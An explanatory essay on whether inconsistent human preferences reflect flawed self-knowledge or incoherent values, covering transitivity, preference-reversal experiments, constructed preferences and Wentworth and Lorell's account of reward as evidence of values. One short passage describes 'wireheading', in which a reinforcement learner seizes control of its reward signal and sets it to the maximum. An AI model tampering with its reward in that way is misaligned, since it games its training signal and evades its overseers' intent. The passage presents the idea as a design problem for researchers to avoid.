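# Inconsistent preferences: does the incoherence lie in our model of our values or in the values themselves?

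## What inconsistent preferences are and where the inconsistency could lie

A preference is a person's or other agent's ranking of one option above another. Preferences are inconsistent when they conflict with each other. For example, someone might rank a first job offer above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first, or agree in January to move house in March and then refuse when the van arrives. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews several decades of experiments on how and when such inconsistencies occur, although most formal theories of choice assume that they don't.

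People disagree about what the misfit indicates. The person may have consistent values but know them poorly or express them badly. The values themselves may conflict. The person may have no settled values, or "preference" may be only an outsider's way of describing what a body does. The answer matters a good deal because doctors, governments and friends all use people's preferences as a guide to what would be good for them.

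A renter offered two flats at a time might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. None of these choices is odd by itself, but together they are inconsistent. If all three flats are free on the same day, the renter can't pick a favourite, because for every flat there is another they like better. And a renter who would pay a little for each swap could end up back in the first flat with less money, which is the idea behind the "money pump" argument against such preferences.

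### Why no numbers fit the cycle

The usual definitions start from one relation, "at least as good as", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines the other terms from it. An agent prefers A to B if they rank A at least as good as B but do not rank B at least as good as A. They are indifferent if they rank each at least as good as the other. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same holds for "at least as good as". A cycle is a set of preferences that loops, like the renter's.

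A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers and equally ranked options get the same number. Write *u*(A) for the number of flat A. The renter's three choices would then require:

*u*(A) > *u*(B)

*u*(B) > *u*(C)

*u*(C) > *u*(A)

The first two lines together give *u*(A) > *u*(C), which contradicts the third. The contradiction doesn't depend on the size of the numbers, so rescaling them can't remove it. More generally, a utility function exists for a finite set of options if and only if the preferences over them are complete and transitive. The numbers represent only the order of the options, so 3, 2 and 1 represent a ranking as well as 300, 2 and 1 do. To "maximise utility" in this sense is only to choose in line with one's own ranking.

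The renter's preferences are complete, since they picked a flat from every pair. A renter who could not say whether they preferred A to B would instead have a gap in their ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sorts gaps by whether the person could fill them in exactly one way (because a full ranking was there to discover), in several ways, or not at all. Many philosophers see nothing irrational in a gap as long as the person could fill it without breaking transitivity. A cycle is worse because a renter can fill a gap without taking anything back, but to remove the cycle they must give up at least one of three preferences, and nothing in the cycle shows which one.

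Philosophers disagree about whether a sensible person must have transitive preferences. Indifference can reasonably fail to be transitive. Imagine a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. A drinker who cannot taste one grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but may still prefer the first cup to the last. It is harder to argue that strict preference can reasonably be intransitive. Suppose speed stands out when a buyer compares cars A and B, safety when they compare B and C, and beauty when they compare A and C. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, see no reason why the buyer could not prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison does change something for the buyer, that change belongs in the description of the car.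 Donald Davidson went further and compared "preferred to" with "longer than". We could not measure length with numbers if "longer than" were not transitive, so we look for an interpretation that makes it transitive. Davidson wanted to treat preference the same way, which would make the renter's cycle a reason to look for another interpretation of what the renter prefers.

### Cycles, contradictions, reversals and changes over time

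People use "inconsistent" to mean at least four things. The most straightforward is a cycle of preferences, and the only formal objection to a cycle is that it violates transitivity.

Preferences are contradictory when someone wants a thing and its absence at once. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) retells a case in the spirit of Philip Pettit, in which John wants to go to the cinema tonight but also doesn't want to, because going would disappoint his mother, who wants to spend the evening with him. Pettit sees no failure of logic here, because John is responding to two different properties of the same evening out. Similarly, the renter can want flat A because it is quiet and want to be rid of it because of its rent. These are partial preferences, each about one aspect of the flat, whereas the formal conditions apply to preferences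 all things considered. The renter would violate the axiom of asymmetry by ranking A above B and B above A at the same moment, all things considered. Most theorists treat asymmetry as part of what the word "prefer" means.

A reversal happens when asking the question differently changes the answer. The renter chooses A over B but names a higher fair rent for B when asked to price both. Each set of answers may be consistent on its own, but the reversal violates invariance, the assumption that a preference stays the same however one describes the options (description invariance) and however one asks about them (procedure invariance). Theorists seldom list invariance among the axioms because the axioms presuppose it. Without it, "the renter prefers A to B" has no single meaning to test. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* shows that a reversal between choosing and pricing implies either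 intransitive preferences or a failure of procedure invariance. It reports an experiment in which 90% of reversals came from failures of procedure invariance and 10% from intransitivity.

Preference reversals also occur outside the laboratory. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed whether new employees were enrolled in the retirement plan by default. Six months after being hired, between 25% and 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when they were enrolled unless they opted out. Employees were free to join or stay out under both arrangements.

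Preferences that change over time do not violate the axioms of ranking, because those axioms apply to preferences held at the same time. Tastes shift with age, hunger and habit, so a person can like a noisy street at twenty and hate it at fifty without being inconsistent. Economists do worry about one kind of change, in which a person predictably abandons a plan when the time comes to carry it out. Beshears and colleagues give a worked example whose numbers can be applied to a house move. Suppose moving takes 4 units of effort on the day and brings 6 units of comfort one period later, and the renter gives half weight to everything that is not happening right now. In advance, the move is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1, so the renter agrees to it. On the day, it is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1, so the renter stays put. The same weighting rule produces both answers. Such a person has two competing sets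 of preferences, each consistent when it is held, and their choices alone do not settle which set represents their interests.

Suppose the renter in the flats example made the three choices on a Monday, a Wednesday and a Friday. If their taste changed during the week, they may never have held all three preferences at once, and the cycle may exist only in the record of their choices.

### Saying, choosing and valuing

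The kind of evidence matters when we claim that someone's preferences are inconsistent. A stated preference is what an agent says it prefers. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the agent's choices. In the simplest version, the renter ranks A at least as high as B if they ever pick A when B is on offer. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Under this definition, preferences are automatically complete, since a person who has to choose will choose something. Most philosophers, and probably most economists now, instead take preferences to be mental states that help explain choices.

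People's choices can differ widely from what is in their interest. Beshears and colleagues mention workers who put all their retirement savings into their own employer's shares. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Investing everything in those shares reveals a preference of sorts, and very likely also a mistake about risk.

Many people assume that underlying values lie behind both what an agent says and what it chooses. "Underlying values" here means whatever, if anything, those statements and choices express or estimate. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Knowing What You Want*, call it an "article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined values which careful questioning can draw out. A renter who says "I care most about light" is reporting a belief about their own values, which, like any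 other belief, can be wrong. Together, such beliefs can be called the renter's self-model of values.

### Five places to look for the fault

Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used a joke about three baseball umpires, which Slovic quotes as an epigraph, to distinguish three views of values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. On this view, values exist as body temperature does, and people report them as well as they can. The second calls pitches as they are, which corresponds to the view that people know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", which corresponds to the view that values don't exist until people state them.

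The renter's cycle could be a slip. They may rank A above B above C, but have taken C over A on the third occasion because they were tired or misread the floor plan. Beshears and colleagues note that complicated options make slips more likely because people misjudge what the options are worth to them. A theory can allow for slips by requiring less consistency. Rieskamp and colleagues describe standards ranging from perfect consistency down to weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that someone who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also picks A over C at least half the time. But many of the violations in their review are systematic, and slips alone would not explain those.

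The fault could instead lie in the renter's model of their own values. Suppose they believe that light matters most to them, but a short journey to work is what would make them content. They choose by light in some comparisons and by the journey in others. Their underlying values would then be consistent, and the cycle would come from their mistaken belief about what they value.

Or the renter understands their own values accurately, and the values themselves conflict. They care about rent, light and quiet, and have no fixed rate at which they would trade one for another. More self-knowledge would only show the conflict more clearly. Some writers doubt that this is a defect. The LessWrong post *Towards sub-agent dynamics and conflict* discusses the suggestion that competing preferences protect an agent against gaming its own internal rewards.

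The inconsistency could also lie in how the options were described when someone wrote down "A, B, C". In Amartya Sen's example, a guest chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, an orange over a small apple, and, out of politeness, the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle if the options are described only as fruit, but not if the description includes "taking the bigger of two apples from my host". The renter's cycle disappears in the same way if we split flat A into two options, A-when-the-alternative-is-B and A-when-the-alternative-is-C. The renter then ranks A-when-the-alternative-is-B first, followed by B, C and A-when-the-alternative-is-C.

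Broome objected that if any redescription of the options is allowed, every cycle can be removed and transitivity no longer rules anything out. He would count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Flat A has the same rooms and the same rent whichever flat it is compared with, so the renter would need a reason to care which flat that is. Mamou answers that standard decision theory takes the person's own picture of the options as given and cannot judge whether that picture is legitimate. This describes the problem fairly but does not solve it, because some other theory would still have to make that judgment.

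Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues more broadly that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Sugden (1991) reports that some economists think choices are consistent only relative to some theory that predicts them. If that is right, calling the renter inconsistent means little more than that our theory failed to predict the renter's choices.

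The remaining possibility is that the renter had no ranking of the flats before somebody asked, and made one up each time from whatever the situation brought to mind. Slovic thinks the evidence favours this view. People may still value things, however. Baruch Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, takes a middle position, arguing that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to build specific preferences from more basic values.

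The three choices fit all five accounts equally well, but how an adviser should respond depends on which account is right. If the cycle was a slip, the adviser can ask the renter to choose again. If the renter's self-model is wrong, the adviser can question what the renter thinks they want. If the renter's values conflict, the adviser can lay out the trade-off without pretending to solve it. If the options were described wrongly, the adviser should find out what the renter took them to be. If the renter has no stable values, the adviser's questions will help to create the renter's answer.

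The retirement plans show why this question matters for policy. If most employees want to save but put off the paperwork, automatic enrolment gives them what they want. If they have no settled wish, the employer is deciding for them whether or not it enrols them automatically. The same doubt applies to surveys that ask what people would pay to protect a river or a forest. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, argue that such surveys demand more thinking than respondents can realistically do, and propose helping people work out their values first.

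The choice is hardest for a friend who has to sign a lease while the renter is abroad, with instructions to take whichever flat the renter would want. If the renter has a hidden ranking of the flats, the friend may guess it right or wrong. If the renter has no ranking, the friend can't guess wrong, but can't follow the instructions either.

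## The view that values are coherent but imperfectly known

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), think that people have underlying values but often don't know them well. If so, the renter's cycle may come from a mistaken picture of their own values, and those values may rank the flats in a consistent order that the renter hasn't worked out yet.

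In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell start from how people talk about their past. One person thought they wanted something, then tried it and found it dull. Another pursued a goal for years and now suspects they were following a social script. A third is embarrassed by what they took, as a teenager, to be the highest purpose of human life. These people are reporting that they had a mistaken belief about their own values, not just that an old urge gave way to a new one.

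Wentworth and Lorell claim that people learn about their values the way a scientist learns about something, by having a description of it and revising that description as evidence comes in. An animal or a program can learn without any such description, in that its behaviour adapts to its surroundings. Wentworth and Lorell treat the fact that talk of learning about our values makes sense to us as strong evidence that something in our heads works like beliefs about values. That seems a little quick, since people also talk fluently about being lucky. But the talk does need some explanation, and a person with no underlying values would have nothing to be wrong about.

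### Reward as evidence

If people learn about their values, they must have evidence, and it is hard to see where that evidence could come from. People can't work out what to want from facts about the world, a problem philosophers call the is-ought gap. The renter could measure the light in flat A exactly and still not know how much light matters to them.

Wentworth and Lorell pair this with a puzzle about what reward signals do. The brain seems to produce something like a reward signal, such as pleasure at a taste or disgust at a smell, and these signals clearly affect what people come to value. But they are not themselves the values, since most people avoid heroin however good it would feel.

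Wentworth and Lorell use each puzzle to solve the other by treating reward signals as the evidence from which people learn what they value. Someone who gets a pleasant signal from a thing raises their estimate of how much they value it, using the same sort of reasoning that leads them to expect rain when the sky is dark. Beliefs about values belong to the same system as a person's other beliefs, so ordinary facts can also change what people think they value.

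Their example is a first taste of escamoles. The diner enjoys the flavour and concludes that escamoles are good. Then somebody mentions that they are ant larvae. The diner pictures a mouthful of squirming larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers the estimate of their value. Another person says that they are very healthy. The diner already believes that health is valuable, so without any new feeling, the diner raises the estimate again, to the extent that they trust this person.

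Later the diner thinks about the disgust. It could have come from their values or from an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouth. The diner knows they have this aversion and that it would have produced disgust whatever their values were. So the disgust is weak evidence about their values, and they partly reverse the earlier downgrade. They may still feel some disgust when the next plate arrives, but they partly override it.

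Statisticians call this step "explaining away". A wet lawn is evidence of rain, but much weaker evidence to someone who knows that the sprinkler was on. To use invented numbers for disgust, suppose that food that goes against a diner's values disgusts them 9 times in 10, and other food disgusts them 1 time in 10. A diner who starts from even odds and then feels disgust should put the odds at 9 to 1 that the food goes against their values. Now suppose that the food is an insect, and that the built-in aversion is enough to cause disgust 9 times in 10 by itself. The diner will then feel disgust 99 times in 100 if the food goes against their values, and 91 times in 100 if it doesn't. The odds after feeling disgust are now 99 to 91, hardly better than even, so the diner can learn very little from the feeling even though it is as strong as before.

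Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had already described an idealised learner of this kind, which they called "value reinforcement learning", mainly as a way to avoid "wireheading". An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to get reward, so it has a reason to take control of the reward signal and set it to the maximum. A learner that treats reward as evidence of what is valuable has no such reason, because tampering with the signal doesn't change what is valuable.

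### What beliefs about values are about

A belief can be wrong only if it is about something. Wentworth and Lorell deny that values are the same as stated preferences, revealed preferences or momentary pleasure, though they use the first two as rough guides. So they need another account of what values could be, which they give in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024).

Wentworth and Lorell ask the reader to imagine a television showing a video of a strange object, which they call a squirgle. Code generated the video, so there is no real squirgle. A viewer can still recognise the squirgle from one minute to the next, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and discover a scratch they had missed. Similarly, Harry Potter doesn't exist, but people know things about him that help them predict what the next page or film will show. Wentworth and Lorell think values are fictional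 in this sense. The reward signals are real events in a brain, just as the books are real objects, and people can learn about their values only through those signals.

On Wentworth and Lorell's definition, a person has values exactly to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes many of their reward signals. Suppose we could record how pleased the renter felt in each of a hundred flats. If three weights, for light, rent and the journey to work, were enough to predict nearly all the reactions, those weights would describe the renter's values about flats. If nothing shorter than the full list of reactions would do, the renter would have no such values. Wentworth and Lorell accept this consequence. They say that a sceptic who denies that people's estimates of their values are estimates of anything would be "entirely correct" if reward signals turned out not to have such a compact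 description.

Since the test is a matter of degree, a single cycle does not settle whether someone's values are coherent. Wentworth has since made a similar point about a farmer who wants his newest hen to be third in the pecking order. If the hens mostly pecked each other in circles, no hen could be third, and the wish would make no sense. If such circles were rare, it still would. Similarly, the renter could have orderly values and still have circular preferences among three particular flats.

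The test is somewhat indefinite because how far something can be compressed depends on what the reader already knows. For example, nobody can shorten a book of random numbers unless the reader already has a copy. Wentworth considers the choice of the right background knowledge an open problem. As a reply in the discussion of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* admits, the definition also works backwards from what look like people's beliefs about values, defining values as whatever those beliefs are about.

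### Changed values and changed beliefs

Wentworth and Lorell use the same idea to separate a change in someone's values from a change in their beliefs about those values. If the squirgle on the screen slowly turns into a different one, the simplest description of the video mentions two squirgles, and the squirgle has changed. If the viewer notices a feathery patch that was there all along, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. Wentworth and Lorell give ageing and pregnancy as examples of changed values, because the body starts to give different reward signals and keeps doing so. Their example of a changed belief is a person who thinks they value power even when getting it does some harm to others, gets the chance to gain it that way, and feels more squeamish than expected. On reflection, they realise they would have felt the same way at any earlier time.

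A renter who loved a noisy street at twenty and hates it at fifty has changed values if they used to enjoy the noise. But if the noise always bothered them and they loved the street for the company, they have only learned more about what they value.

One commenter worried that this equates value with reward, and gave the example of rats deprived of salt. The rats find salt unpleasant at first and pleasant once they are short of it, but it seems more sensible to say that they valued a stable body throughout than that their values changed. The reply was that the compression test already gives this result. Under that test, values have not changed if one set of them accounts for the signals before and after the deprivation as well as two sets would.

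Another commenter raised a harder case, in which a child whose friends all believe in hard work may come to feel good about dutiful work. If the same child's parents had praised puzzle-solving, the child would have come to feel good about insight instead. Looking back, the adult may not know whether to endorse what happened. The test can show that the child's reward signals changed, but not whether the adult should be glad they did.

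### How ordered values can produce a cycle

Suppose that flats A, B and C are truly worth 10, 9 and 8 to the renter. A has a scruffy side entrance, which the renter hardly cares about. But C has a marble hall, which makes A look so shabby that A seems worth 3 less whenever the renter compares the two. B's entrance is smart enough that B seems worth no less when compared with C.

| Comparison | What the flats seem worth | The renter's choice | The choice by true worth |
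|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 and 9 | A | A |
| B and C | 9 and 8 | B | B |
| C and A | 8 and 7 | C | A |

The renter chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, although their values rank the flats in a consistent order. If they notice that scruffy entrances always look worse after marble ones, they can explain the feeling away as the diner did, add the 3 back, and take flat A. Economists who practise "preference purification" also assume that coherent values lie behind inconsistent choices, and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have had without errors of reasoning.

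The example also shows that consistent choices can rest on mistaken judgments. If A seemed only 1 worse than it is when compared with C, the renter would still choose A over C, and nobody would notice the error. If A seemed 3 worse in every comparison, the renter would rank B first, then C, then A, which is a transitive ranking that puts the best flat last. Mistakes like these produce a cycle only if they vary from one comparison to another.

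We also can't tell from the cycle which comparison went wrong. Suppose instead that flats A, B and C are truly worth 7, 9 and 8, so B is the best. B is dark, and A looks so bright beside it that it seems worth 10 instead of 7. The renter now compares 10 with 9, then 9 with 8, then 8 with 7. These are the figures in the table, so the choices are the same. More generally, reversing any one of the three choices turns the cycle into a ranking, and each reversal puts a different flat on top. So the friend with the lease can't tell which flat the renter values most just by assuming that the renter's values are ordered.

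The renter could get more evidence by looking at A again on a day when they have seen neither a marble hall nor a dark flat. If A then feels like a 10, the marble hall caused the cycle, and if it feels like a 7, the dark flat did. Wentworth and Lorell's account is most persuasive here, because it treats the renter's doubt as something that further experience can resolve. But it works only if the feelings settle once the distractions are gone.

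### Whether only stated preferences can be inconsistent

Some people think that the feelings must eventually settle. On the forum LessWrong, one participant claimed that stated preferences can be inconsistent but real preferences can't. The example was a cycle of preferences about ice cream. Like the renter's cycle, it leaves no best outcome to aim for, so the participant concluded that it can't be anybody's real preference.

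The same participant thought that people who feel torn, for instance over abortion, have a single scale of value, with some considerations for, some against, and many unpleasant ones they haven't yet faced. In this account, the conflict goes away once they face them. Someone might say that killing is never acceptable but allow an exception when asked about self-defence. On this view, their preference was the same throughout, and the question only led them to correct a hasty statement of it.

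An opponent replied that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences fit a utility function if they meet four conditions, but not that anyone's preferences meet them. The theorem covers preferences between gambles as well as between guaranteed outcomes. Its conditions are completeness, transitivity, independence (mixing two gambles with the same third one should not change which of them you prefer) and continuity (if B lies between A and C in your ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B). The opponent said that their own preferences violate at least independence and continuity, and that they still endorse those preferences after years of thought.

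The first participant would not accept that values themselves could be incoherent until given a hard example. The opponent asked what kind of example would count. No example can count against the claim that values are coherent if the reply is always that more reflection would show these are not the person's real preferences. The first participant expected either to uncover the real values beneath any example or to show that its consequences were unacceptable to the person with those preferences. That is a prediction about how such conversations go, and it does not specify how much unsuccessful reflection would show the claim to be false. The participant also conceded that, in theory, reflection could end in a cycle that nothing resolves.

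A third participant pointed out that the argument assumes preferences are well defined. The ice cream case shows only that they have to be consistent if they are well defined. People who often can't decide have some reason to doubt that assumption.

The opponent has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it helps the renter less than one might hope. The opponent agreed that transitivity is a requirement of reason and saw no good grounds for keeping an intransitive preference after reflection. So neither side offered an example of a cycle that someone had thought over and decided to keep. The exchange does show that defenders of hidden consistency need to say what would make their claim false. Wentworth and Lorell do so, since they agree that there are no values to find if reward signals don't compress.

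### Byrnes's objection

The escamoles example depends on the diner being entitled to discount the disgust. Wentworth and Lorell return to the television example to defend this kind of discounting. If the left half of the screen suddenly turned blue, a viewer would think the television had broken, not that half the squirgle had become a blue square. Similarly, they say, a person who feels a drug rush thinks something is interfering with their reward signals, not that their values have suddenly changed.

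Steven Byrnes, a physicist and AI researcher who writes about the brain, disagrees with this part more than with the rest. Some people do say that they love a drug and value it, while others say that it hacks their reward system. Byrnes thinks the difference lies in how they feel about themselves. A thing can seem good or bad, and the thought of *myself pursuing that thing* can separately seem good or bad. When both seem good, the person says "I want this". When the thing seems good but the thought of pursuing it seems bad, the person calls the attraction an urge that comes from outside. In *The Active Self*, part of a series on how people picture their own minds, Byrnes calls these "internalized" desires and "externalized" urges. He also argues there that the inner self that supposedly does the wanting doesn't correspond to anything real.

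So when someone says "that isn't my real value" about a drug craving, they may be disowning it because they find the thought of being a drug user unappealing, perhaps for social reasons, rather than because they have discovered that the craving is a faulty signal. Their motives would then be producing the disowning too. Byrnes's other example is a person who takes an allergy pill and gets more and more tired. At first they blame the pill. Later they say that they don't care about work or New Year's resolutions and just want to sleep. The cause of the tiredness hasn't changed, but at some point they began to treat it as their own wish.

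The renter's marble hall works the same way. Suppose two renters have the same feeling in the hallway. One would be ashamed to care about an entrance, so they call the feeling a distortion and add the 3 back. The other is proud of having good taste and says that they do want to live somewhere handsome. Flat A is worth 10 by the first renter's reckoning and less by the second's. The worked example uses the first renter's reckoning without justification.

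A reply defended the account by pointing out that people's picture of the world includes themselves. If a drug and *myself taking the drug* produce different reward signals, a person can estimate a separate value for each. This point is correct, and it lets Wentworth and Lorell accept most of what Byrnes describes. But it leaves his complaint unanswered, because it doesn't show which signals a person should discount.

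One reader of the first post thought that two people with the same signals could disagree about which ones to discount, with no further evidence to settle it. For example, someone who loses interest in singing while ill could say that the illness is distorting their feelings, or that what they value is singing while healthy, and both descriptions fit everything they felt. The defence was that useful quantities often have some uncertainty that no data can remove. In a simple model of a gas, the temperature sets how widely the particles' speeds vary, and an observer who knew every particle's velocity would still be slightly unsure of the temperature. If people disagreed about their values despite similar signals, the difference would come from their starting assumptions.

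The comparison with temperature seems to understate the uncertainty about the renter's values. With many particles, the remaining uncertainty about the temperature is tiny, but for the renter we are still unsure whether A or B is the best flat.

In a further thought experiment from the discussion of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, you lose all your reward signals and get a device that lets you program new ones. You would probably try to restore something like the old ones, using what you remember of your values. Your values would then determine the signals, although the signals were supposed to be the evidence for the values. The reply compared this to a messaging service that loses its database and restores it from a backup copy. The database is still the normal source of the messages, even though it was once restored from the copy. That is a fair answer for a rare accident, but people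 quite often try to make themselves enjoy what they already think is worthwhile, and to a small extent they too are using their values to set their reward signals.

### What changed in 2025

Wentworth restated the account in early 2025 and called it roughly right, because he knew of no other model that fitted how people come to value things. He added that it is an empirical claim that should be testable, and that if it isn't at least approximately true, it probably makes no sense to talk about a person's values as he defines them.

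That November, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, he suggested that people look for their own values by imagining various things and noticing which ones produce a feeling of "yumminess" or longing. He contrasted this feeling with what other people say one ought to value. He also wrote that we don't really know what human values are, or whether they are a real thing at all.

Byrnes replied that some social norms become people's own. A twelve-year-old may passionately want to wear a crop top with giant sweatpants. She got the idea from older teenagers and celebrities, but would be insulted to hear that she was only copying. Wentworth agreed that the wish is truly hers if the style itself produces the longing. If she actually longs to be liked, then she values being liked and is mistaken in thinking she values the clothes. Asking what produces the longing is a useful way to catch a mistaken self-model,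 and it would also work for a renter who wants a smart address mainly because their parents would admire it.

It works less well for signals that people want to disown. Another commenter compared a heroin addict with a gay man in a society that condemns them both. Both feel a strong longing and are ashamed of it, so looking for longing gives the same answer for both. The commenter thought the addict is right about what he wants to want, while the gay man is mistaken. In the same discussion, Wentworth described drugs like heroin as a way for people to overwrite their values. In 2024 he and Lorell had used the drug rush as their main example of interference that leaves values unchanged. Both remarks can be true, since one rush is not a long addiction, but Wentworth hasn't said where interference stops and a change of values begins.

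Two weeks later, in *The Ambiguity of "Human Values" Is A Feature, Not A Bug*, Wentworth called "human values" a placeholder for something he can't yet describe clearly. He still thinks it differs from preferences, goals, morals and emotions, and he hopes to fill in the description as he understands the structure of the mind better. He also wrote that Byrnes had given "pretty compelling arguments" that his account is not yet fully right.

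## The view that people have no stable values to discover

Wentworth and Lorell accept that a person whose reactions followed no compact pattern would have no values to learn about. Many psychologists who study decisions think people are often in roughly that position, especially when a choice is complicated or unfamiliar. They speak of constructed preferences, which people form while answering or choosing rather than retrieve from memory. This is the third umpire's view in Tversky and Thaler's joke. If this view is right, the renter's cycle arose because slightly different questions led to inconsistent answers.

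The main evidence comes from experiments that change something about the question that shouldn't matter, and then check whether the answer changes too.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known experiments of this kind come from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They gave 173 male students pairs of bets with nearly the same average payout. One bet in each pair offered a likely small prize and the other an unlikely large one, as in this pair:

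| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. A student with a single ranking of the bets should ask more for the bet he chose. But 127 of the 173 students (73%) asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83% of the students never made it. Students rated their preferences just as strong when they later reversed them as when they didn't, so the reversals did not come from closely balanced choices.

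Random slips would not produce such a lopsided pattern. Across all the pairs, the answers were distributed like this:

| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Suppose each student truly preferred one bet in every pair, but gave the wrong answer with probability *r* when choosing and *s* when pricing. Choice and price then match when both answers are right or both are wrong, so the share of matching answers minus the share of mismatched ones equals (1 − 2*r*)(1 − 2*s*). Here that is 54.4% − 45.6%, or 0.088. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the true preference was for the safe bet. The product of the two matching cells minus the product of the two mismatched cells is 0.026, which should equal *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*r*)(1 − 2*s*). So *p*(1 − *p*) would have to be about 0.29.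 Its maximum is 0.25, so this model of errors can't fit the data.

Lichtenstein and Slovic explained the reversals by how people set prices. Someone pricing a bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards, usually not far enough. This barely inflates the price of a bet that is almost certain to win $4, but it greatly inflates the price of one that offers $16 and will probably lose. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets, so the odds count for more. In a second experiment, with other bets, students named the most they would pay to play each bet instead of the least they would sell it for. Their prices for the long shots were much lower relative to the average payout. After choosing the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 51% of the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment. Slovic describes a later test in which some of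 the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two. These are harder to convert into a price than a sum of money is, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* repeated the study with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Of the gamblers who chose the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the other.

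The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried in 1979 to show that these results had no bearing on economics. They listed thirteen possible explanations, including that people behave oddly when psychologists run the experiment, and designed experiments to control for them, but the reversals persisted. Slovic credits two later teams with eliminating the reversals in markets that had repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, although Collins and James (2015) say one of those teams only reduced them. Either way, penalties can teach people to give consistent answers without showing which of the two original answers was right.

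Reversals also occur in choices that don't involve gambles. Slovic reports an experiment in which 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, while 75% put a higher cash price on the later payment. In another, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less for each life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing and filled it in so that the two seemed equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied that they would choose the programme that saved more lives.

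Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed eleven students who had made reversals while playing for real winnings. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three only after hearing how the money pump worked, and two refused. In the transcript of one interview, a student has three times chosen a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600, but values the first bet at 400 points and the second at 550. Lichtenstein offers to sell him the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy that back for 401. The student agrees to each step, ends up with neither bet and 149 fewer points, and laughs. He sees that he could avoid the loss by pricing the long shot below 400, but says that he wouldn't part with it for so little and would be changing his answer "Just to make myself look rational". He also won't say that he'd be happier playing the long shot.

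This student stood by both of his answers under pressure, so it would be odd to say that he had no preferences. But he seems to lack a single ranking that accounts for both.

### Orderly prices around an arbitrary number

People's answers are often orderly even if they make up their preferences as they go along. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) suggest that an arbitrary number can influence how much people will pay for products, but that people still value those products consistently relative to one another. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay, knowing that a real sale could depend on either answer. Students whose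 digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

Ariely and colleagues think people often have only a rough range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would consider paying anything from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine, and somebody asks whether they would buy it for $25. The student could say yes or no, and happens to say yes. To be consistent with that answer, the student must now value a better bottle at more than $25, and later prices must fit it too. The later answers are orderly because they follow from the first, even though the first was arbitrary.

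More experience doesn't necessarily correct the first answer. In another experiment, people listened to a piercing noise. One group then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and another group whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of it. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but the 50-cent group wanted about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group about 40. The gap hadn't closed after nine rounds. When people bid against each other in small groups in an auction, the bids within each group grew closer together, but groups with different starting numbers stayed far apart. When people were given three starting numbers in turn, the first influenced their answers more than the most recent.

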